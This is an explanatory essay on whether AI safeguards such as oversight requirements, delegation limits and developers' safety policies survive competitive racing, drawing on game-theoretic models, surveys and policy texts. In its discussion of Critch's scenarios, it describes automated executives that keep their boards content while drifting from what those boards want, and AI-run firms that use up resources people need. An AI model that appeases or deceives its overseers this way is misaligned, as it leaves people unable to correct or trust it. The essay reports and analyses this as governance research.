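# Whether safeguards against harmful competition survive the competition they are meant to contain

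## What are process-level safeguards, and why might competition wear them down?

A process-level safeguard is a rule or institution that constrains how many actors interact, rather than the design of one AI system or the conduct of one firm. A law that requires every developer to let an outside inspector test its chatbots before release is a process-level safeguard, while training one chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs is not, because it protects people only from that chatbot. Proposals about AI risk contain three main kinds. An oversight requirement, such as the yearly roadworthiness test for cars, is a duty to undergo inspection, audit, testing or licensing, or to report to someone who can object. A delegation limit keeps certain decisions with people, or requires a person's approval before a machine acts, as when a pharmacist must sign off a prescription before a dispensing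 robot releases the pills. Competition rules are antitrust and related laws on mergers, market power and agreements between rivals, such as the law that forbids two garages from agreeing to fix prices.

Interest in such safeguards comes from a worry that companies and states may each value safety and still expect to lose ground if they slow down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a collective-action problem, in which everyone responds reasonably to their own circumstances but the combined result is less safe. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about late-stage work on artificial general intelligence becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this line in arguing that rivalry could push laboratories into a race to the bottom.

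In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three anonymous rounds in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The panel gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (more than a million deaths, for instance, or more than $100 billion in losses) if nobody added further protections. This figure is an average of the experts' judgments, not a measured frequency. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance no longer exceeded 10%. They expected protections to work, but the scenario assumed those protections were already in place, so the estimate leaves open whether competitors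 would keep them.

### Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes

In 2021, the researcher Andrew Critch described the worry in general terms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He defined a "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, as a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the path and the rest follow, but who is at the front can change several times on the way. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one member of the group out of the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

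His main illustration is a fictional scenario, the "production web", which has several versions. In version 1a, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside their network. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Courts cannot establish harm because goods are cheap and the antitrust standard is consumer welfare. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and arable land. In version 1b, engineers are automated before managers, but the outcome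 is the same.

Version 1c introduces a fairly ambitious oversight requirement. Some banks automate and keep pace, so records of the transactions survive. Governments use these records and require the firms and their banks to report regularly and in detail on what they spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies. Their economies boom, with higher output and export revenue and more goods and services for citizens. Countries with stricter regulation eventually relax it "or fall behind in significance".

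A strict country that relaxes its rules openly gives up protection, but one that keeps them also ends up with less, because its unchanged law covers a shrinking share of the world's production. Both outcomes depend on conditions that the story takes for granted: the firms can move, the gains to the lax country are large and visible, and the strict country has no hold over the firms, for example as a market they need.

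Critch offers no data or formal model for any of this, and readers have challenged him on it. One reviewer, who otherwise thought the post among the most important written on the subject, was not convinced that the economy would always make the most efficient change available, as it does in every version of the scenario. The reviewer pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers can revolt, but expected that more work on the scenarios could answer most of this objection. The objection matters for safeguards because a firm with some slack can keep a costly rule. Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how costly a rule must be before firms drop it. Another reader thought that the largest dangers come from the goals of particular AI agents and that the post draws attention away from them.

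Critch accepts that competition does not always become a race to the bottom. He cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among providers of regulation, noting that "not all RAAPs [robust agent-agnostic processes] are bad". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits competition with much of human progress but warns that it might transfer social functions to AI whether or not this benefits people. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all change the outcome.

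### Why he would intervene on the process

Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop behind it, meaning feedback that returns the system to its course after a disturbance, as a thermostat restores a room's temperature after someone opens a window. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce, which rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including human labour. If someone persuades one company to keep its human managers, the competitive pressure remains and a rival takes that company's place.

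Critch describes two kinds of intervention. One changes the agents, by ensuring that each has strong preferences against pushing humans aside. The other changes the process, by reducing competitive production pressure to "a more tolerable level" and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch calls both valuable and arguably necessary. He does not say what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given industry, or what the people involved would need to see before they accepted that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

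Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, recommended studying the structure of a market before the behaviour of particular firms. In a comment posted as tkgilbert, he suggested asking whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator, and whether unions exist. He thought the most likely path to disaster was through market failures that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

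A rule that lowers competitive pressure usually does so by making somebody slower or less profitable. If competition removes slow producers, it also gives producers a reason to get rid of rules that slow them down, and gives governments that want their business a reason to help. Critch's argument for working on the process is therefore also a reason to doubt that such work will last, unless the intervention changes what competitors gain by keeping it. Critch thought the problems were tractable, but his post aims to describe them and leaves solutions aside. When he later wrote about encouraging industries that serve specifically human needs, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), a commenter asked how this would work in practice.

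*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to the institutions that would enforce safeguards. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, ideas need human minds to spread through, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. AI could weaken that dependence in all three at once, and a loss in one speeds up losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on shaping law and public opinion, which then lets them automate further. Using one system to guard another may only move the problem. For example, a state that taxes AI profits to support displaced workers no longer relies on those workers for revenue, while they now rely on the state. The paper recommends mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy,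 but expects limits of this kind to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value such measures sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to circumvent them, and without wide adoption, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

In a critique from the following year, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only positive feedback, which reinforces a risk, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–1812 and American screenwriters did in 2023 when they demanded protective rules on AI. He also doubts that the whole world would decline in the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. His "social singularity" is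 a break in social life caused by the mere expectation of transformative AI, perhaps early enough to redirect the technology. Jedlička concedes that he has not turned these mechanisms into a method for building scenarios, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before any such break. Resistance is a possible source of support for safeguards that Kulveit and colleagues underrate. The divergence between countries is less reassuring, because the firms in version 1c exploit differences between countries' rules.

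### Four channels of erosion

A safeguard erodes when it demands or achieves less than before, and neither evidence of lower risk nor a better way to reach the same protection can explain the change. The yearly car test is a simple way to show the four channels through which competition might cause erosion.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The garages' trade association, for example, might persuade the ministry to let it draft the pass mark, and then set a low one. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have a motive for capture, since some forms of regulation would reduce their future profits.

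Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving an activity, or threatening to move it, to the place or regulator with the weakest rules. For example, a driver might register a car at a cousin's address across the border, where cars don't have to be tested. Metric gaming means improving the measured quantity without improving what it is meant to measure, as when a driver borrows good tyres for the morning of the test.

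An actor is at a competitive disadvantage when it loses ground by keeping a safeguard that its rivals do not. A garage that fails cars with worn brakes, for example, loses customers to one that passes them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom as starting here, when one company cuts its spending on safety and others feel they must do the same. Competitive disadvantage is also the motive behind the other channels. A firm that is losing business can drop a voluntary safeguard, but to escape one required by law it has to lobby, relocate or find a way to pass the test without meeting its purpose.

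Large companies describe these pressures in public. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a collection of corporate statements about AI risk, includes a warning from the information-services company Wolters Kluwer that trying to keep up with rivals could lead some suppliers to "cut corners or skip steps". It also includes statements that AI governance standards are diverging between regions, and that metrics that fail to capture a risk lead to the wrong precautions. These statements show that firms recognise the temptation to cut corners, but not how often they give in to it, and Wolters Kluwer was talking about other companies.

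### Text, enforcement and effect

A safeguard can erode in three places, and an observer who watches only one of them will miss the rest.

The written rule may weaken, as when parliament changes the car test from every year to every third year or removes brakes from the list of things the test covers. This form of weakening is the easiest to detect because laws and policies have dated versions that can be compared. It happens in the countries in version 1c that relax their reporting rules.

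A rule may remain law after enforcement lapses. For example, a law may still require a certificate even though police have stopped asking for it and the fine has not risen in thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar with limits on delegation, where companies may hand authority to AI systems regardless of the letter of the law. A firm that consults its human board before each deal is slower than one that doesn't, and an outsider may not notice the difference. Detecting a lapse requires records of inspections, penalties and refusals, which the enforcing body may not publish.

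A safeguard may also lose its effect while the rule and its enforcement continue. For example, car inspectors may test lamps and tyres as diligently as ever when the dangerous faults are now in the software. In version 1a of the production web, auditors keep auditing after the transactions have left the currencies they can trace, and antitrust courts apply a consumer-welfare standard that cheap goods always satisfy. Kulveit and colleagues describe elections and oversight boards that persist formally but no longer control much. This form of erosion is the hardest to establish because the documents and inspection logs all look normal, so someone has to measure the harm itself.

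### Telling erosion from justified revision

Rules should change as knowledge changes. A regulator that never relaxed a rule would waste effort on dangers that had passed, and would probably lose support for the rules that still matter. Four questions help distinguish erosion from sensible revision.

1. Did the demand fall? The comparison has to cover what the rule requires, how often anyone enforces it, and what protection results. A longer document can demand less than the one it replaces.
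2. Did evidence of lower risk come first? Studies that appear after the decision deserve less weight, because the people who made the decision had a reason to look for them. The evidence must also concern risk. That a rival has dropped the same precaution is evidence about costs, and the danger may be just as great as before.
3. Who asked for the change? A request from the regulated industry does not condemn a revision, since the industry often knows best which rules are pointless. It is a reason to examine the other answers more closely.
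4. Was there an equivalent protection to replace what went? "Equivalent" means that it covers the same harm with similar force. A promise to publish a report does not replace a power to stop a sale.

Suppose a country starts requiring car inspections every two years instead of every year. The change is a revision if accident records from the previous decade showed that modern cars rarely develop dangerous faults within two years, and the ministry added roadside brake checks for older vehicles. This is true even if motorists' groups had campaigned for the change. It is erosion if the ministry acted because drivers were registering their cars abroad, commissioned its safety study afterwards and added no new checks. In real cases the answers will often be mixed, especially on the second question, where only the firm that wants the change may have the evidence.

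Enforcement of a safeguard can lapse without competition, such as when a budget shrinks or a minister loses interest. To attribute even clear erosion to competition, an investigator therefore needs further evidence: a change that closely follows a rival's move, a decision-maker who cites rivals as the reason, or a comparison showing that actors sheltered from competition kept the same safeguard while exposed ones dropped it.

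## How costly must a safeguard be before competitors drop it?

Suppose two firms sell competing AI services, and each must decide whether to keep a safeguard, such as a month of outside testing before every release. If both keep it, each earns 10. If both drop it, each earns 8, because accidents drive some customers away from the whole industry. If only one drops it, it reaches the market first and earns 13, while the other earns 5.

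| A firm's earnings | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it | 10 | 5 |
| Firm drops it | 13 | 8 |

If its rival keeps the safeguard, a firm earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the firm earns 8 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. Dropping it earns 3 more in either case, so both firms drop it and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

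Now suppose that keeping the safeguard brings a firm a further 4, through customers' trust, cheaper insurance or avoided lawsuits. If its rival keeps the safeguard, the firm earns 14 by keeping it and 13 by dropping it. If its rival drops the safeguard, the firm earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. Both firms therefore keep it. The benefit has to exceed 3, the private gain from dropping the safeguard, so a benefit of 2 would have changed nothing. The harm that the safeguard prevents affects the payoffs only if some of the cost reaches the firm, even if an accident would cost the public 1,000.

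The benefit of a safeguard may also depend on whether the rival keeps it. If customers cannot tell the two firms apart and trust the industry only when both test, the firms get the extra 4 only when both keep the safeguard. Each firm then does better by matching its rival. It gets 14 rather than 13 by keeping the safeguard if the rival keeps it, and 8 rather than 5 by dropping it if the rival does. The safeguard can therefore last or stay abandoned, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Repeated dealings, detection and fines can also change the calculation.

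### Racing to the Precipice

Real firms can also keep part of a safeguard. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

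A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

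s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises the risk because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being reckless. A larger µ lowers the risk because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

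| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to have any chance of winning. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, which is just low enough to deter the runner-up from undercutting it. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when the race is closer.

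One exception is that extra teams slightly reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the weak teams that take risks rarely win. With µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Another is that public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low.

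These results depend on strong assumptions. Safety brings a team no benefit from customers or insurers, so the model has no counterpart to the extra 4 in the two-firm example. Teams compete for one prize and decide only once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts corners. The model also fixes how much speed a team loses for each gain in safety, which rules out a precaution that removes most of the risk with little delay. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries, all of which would change n or e.

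### What later models change

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds and lets developers copy whichever strategy has earned most. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they lose their earnings to a setback.

When the final prize is near and large, developers who all cut corners collect it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. The group does better with safety if s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads by copying only if p is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because a lone corner-cutter takes the whole prize instead of half.

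When unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for p are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers play safe without a regulator. Between the thresholds, regulation helps because developers become unsafe even though they would all be better off safe. Han and colleagues conclude that below 0.33 regulation can do harm by delaying benefits. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which would not fully count a disaster that fell mainly on the public. This weakens the case for leaving developers alone when p is low.

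In two papers from 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that observe and respond to each other. One of the papers, *Racing to Ruin*, studies two firms that each develop a technology until they stop for good. A disaster would end the profits of both. Each firm compares the percentage that further development would add to its future profits with the risk that this development would trigger the disaster. If another step adds 5% to all future profits and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 6%, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

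The heads of two AI companies described that second position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the added profit. When news of a stop travels slowly, both may keep racing forever because neither can count on the other to respond in time. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, no matter what.

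In one of their two models, Fudenberg and Koh (2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*) let firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Risk arises only when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Faster safety research favours restraint. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In both models, firms judge the danger accurately. A firm that underestimated it would race as if the risk were low.

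*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how strong competitive pressure might be among three laboratories. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, competing laboratories finish the race in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

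Gan measures the burden of safety by the fall in risk that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is nearly the same as probability when it is small. Impatience and counting only its own share of the danger would alone lead a laboratory to refuse a month that lowered this hazard by less than 0.0075. At the racing pace, laboratories refuse a month that would lower it by 0.083. The difference comes from the hope of beating rivals to the commercial prize.

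The figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90% in the main case. Both shares are smaller if Gan removes the laboratories' disregard for shared danger from the model before removing the contest.

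The direction of two other results matters more for safeguards. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway. If a rule makes every laboratory use a quarter of its computing power for safety but doesn't limit speed, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model.

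The later models also limit when the 2013 warning about information applies. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close their rivals are but cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and learning this promptly makes it safer to stop. Gan considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately, so that none can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. He notes, however, that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. A safeguard that discloses whether each firm has complied is therefore more promising than one that only ranks firms by capability.

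Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to study language models, reports that an unsafe choice earned 1.4 more per round than a safe one, whatever the opponent did. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would later suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

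Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people safer, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, and the clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The estimated effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, and companies may behave differently from players in a short game. Still, the result about opponents suggests that raising the private penalty for recklessness may achieve less than assuring each side that the other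 is being careful.

### Christiano and Critch on small costs

Critch's production web scenario relies on the assumption that even a modest cost eventually forces competitors to drop a safeguard. In the comments under his post, Paul Christiano replied that the cost of preserving human values is too small to have that effect. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on things that people value, while everyone else reinvests 99%. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the reinvestment rate, the share falls less, to about 69% of what it was (10,000^−0.04). Christiano added that ordinary taxes move more wealth than this from high savers to low savers, and that war moves far more.

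Critch agreed that supporting humans is a small burden in the long run. He worried about the early period, when several groups are racing and a small lead can change who sets the terms. He described a company board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that its decisions still reflect what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no one arranges a deal. He also imagined a faster, less careful business culture growing inside one country, too gradually to alarm anyone, until that country's rival copies it to keep up.

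Part of the disagreement is about how much the safeguard sets a firm back. A safeguard that takes 3% of a firm's income once leaves the firm 3% smaller, but one that shrinks it by 3% every year relative to a rival leaves it 26% smaller after ten years. Christiano's group pays for its values mainly out of consumption and keeps investing at almost the same rate as everyone else. Critch's board gives up speed, and he expects the loss to compound. Another commenter suggested that the dispute might depend on how much checking the meetings involve. If a small team can check the machine in a couple of days, the safeguard takes little effort at first, and competition explains why it is lost. If checking takes a large share of the effort that went into building the machine, then the machine is already far from doing what its owners want.

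Christiano is right only if careful firms can invest and trade nearly as fast as careless ones and their AI systems reliably pursue their owners' interests. He thought the machines in Critch's story plainly did not, since they kept the board content while drifting away from what it wanted. Critch's view requires an early advantage large enough to decide who dominates, gained in steps small enough that nobody intervenes. Christiano asked why ruthless firms would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing and also invested. Critch answered that careful groups would often seek influence by copying or funding the ruthless ones. Christiano was not persuaded, because he saw no reason why competing firms in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves did.

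The other disagreement is about bargaining. One participant noted that the United States, its allies and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world economy, and for a larger share of its AI and computing industries. Their governments regulate companies for reasons much less serious than preventing extinction, and could accept a large slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. On that view, even a safeguard that slows companies a lot can survive if the few actors able to impose it agree to do so. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more. Neither man measured how much a real safeguard slows a firm, and their disagreement cannot be settled without such figures.

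### When competition raises safety

Competition helps preserve a safeguard when customers, courts or insurers reward a firm for keeping it by more than the firm would gain from dropping it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), discuss such market, legal and reputational incentives, but they expect competition to lead firms to invest too little in safety. Aviation is the usual example of an industry where these incentives are strong. Hunt, in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), describes the industry's adoption of AI as slow and cautious.

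*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model of how this can happen. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays penalties. Spending on safety therefore lowers an agency's costs, and an agency with lower costs takes business from its rivals. The more alike their services are, the more business it takes. Competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

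The company that supplies the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The agencies' spending is compared only with what the industry would like, so even if they spend more than that, it may still be too little for the public.

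Competition favours a safeguard in this way only if the firm that causes harm bears enough of it, soon enough, to outweigh the gain from speed. Buyers or courts must also be able to tell which firm was careless. Harm from a travel chatbot's bad advice can meet these conditions. They are hardest to meet for catastrophic risks, which Tsoy excludes. A firm cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and customers cannot learn from an accident that has never happened.

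The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues do not expect existing incentives to be enough. They gave competitive dynamics the joint-highest severity score on the assumption that present practices continue, and those practices already include pressure from customers, courts and concern for reputation. The ranking of the top risks is uncertain, because the 95% interval around the 16.6% chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with the interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%). The survey's definition also covers races between states, which have little reason to fear insurers or dissatisfied customers. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and held developers and governing bodies most responsible for addressing them. Much of the harm would therefore fall on people whose losses a firm does not count when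 deciding whether to keep a safeguard.

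## Have AI developers kept their own safety commitments under competition?

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections it will apply if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise that before releasing a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will block requests for that help and guard the model against theft. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the protections are ready. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and by October 2025 thirteen organisations had one.

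A developer's safety policy binds only that developer, so it is not itself a process-level safeguard. But California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar documents. Developers can also rewrite their own policies whenever they like, so if competition weakens commitments, the effect should appear early in these policies.

### Clauses about rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. At least six developers referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline. A model that helps people make weapons adds a great deal of risk to a world without AI, but it may seem to add almost none if a rival's model already gives the same help.

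Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government authorities. Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop them. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause. It could now lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It replaced the commitment to consult government authorities with a promise to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

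OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, had no clause about competitors. The April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework*, forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But if a rival releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum falls if the rival weakens its own.

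In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line to its safety framework under which its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the line that September, but the new text still takes competitors into account. It describes some protections as much less valuable unless the whole industry applies them, and it lets the company lower a model's security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats September as the first time the company used competitors as a baseline. The February line, which Williams and colleagues quote, shows that Google DeepMind had already made its commitments depend on competitors, though in different terms.

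### What a firm would have to know

The motive for the clauses is reasonable, since a protection takes money and time, and a firm may wonder why it should spend either on one that leaves the world no safer. But to rely on that argument, a firm has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can.

A firm that wants to lower its protections in response to a rival must show that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a firm may have to rely on published test results and press releases, which may be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it lowers its own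 protections without the justification its policy requires.

The firm must also show that the rival's protections are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret for commercial or security reasons, and an outsider testing the model will not see all of them. Two firms can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Underestimating a rival's protections leads to the same mistake as overestimating its model, and competitive pressure gives the firm a motive to do both.

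Finally, the firm must show that total risk would hardly rise. For misuse, this requires that bad actors know about the rival's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths may be more useful together. A would-be terrorist might also use the best-known model rather than the most dangerous one, in which case lowering the best-known model's protections would help him even though a more dangerous model was already available.

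Accidents are a simpler case. If one chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to harm. Two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster through loss of control create a combined risk of about 2% if the risks are independent. The combined risk could be higher if the systems exchanged code or amplified each other's behaviour.

Even firms that made these judgments perfectly could lower standards. Standards may fall suddenly, if one developer's retreat sets off a race to the bottom, or gradually, through steps that each look harmless. For example, if every firm regards a 5% rise in total risk as too small to matter, ten such rises would compound to a 63% increase.

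Williams and colleagues analyse what the clauses permit and report no case in which a firm used one. They also identify legal risks that might deter a firm from using one. A company that recognises a danger, adds a protection and later removes it because a rival has none would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold each of several asbestos companies liable for a worker's illness, even if precautions at any one of them would not have prevented it.

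### Anthropic drops the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 on 24 February. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. The new version leaves out that language. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also moves several of the more demanding measures into the recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

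An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
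| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

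Neither commitment to delay applies if several firms are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the models of racing predict the most pressure to cut corners. The commitments also do not apply if Anthropic knows too little about its competitors, because both require clear or strong evidence about them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It hopes that developers will show one another convincingly that they are being careful, which would make the second commitment more useful.

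Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

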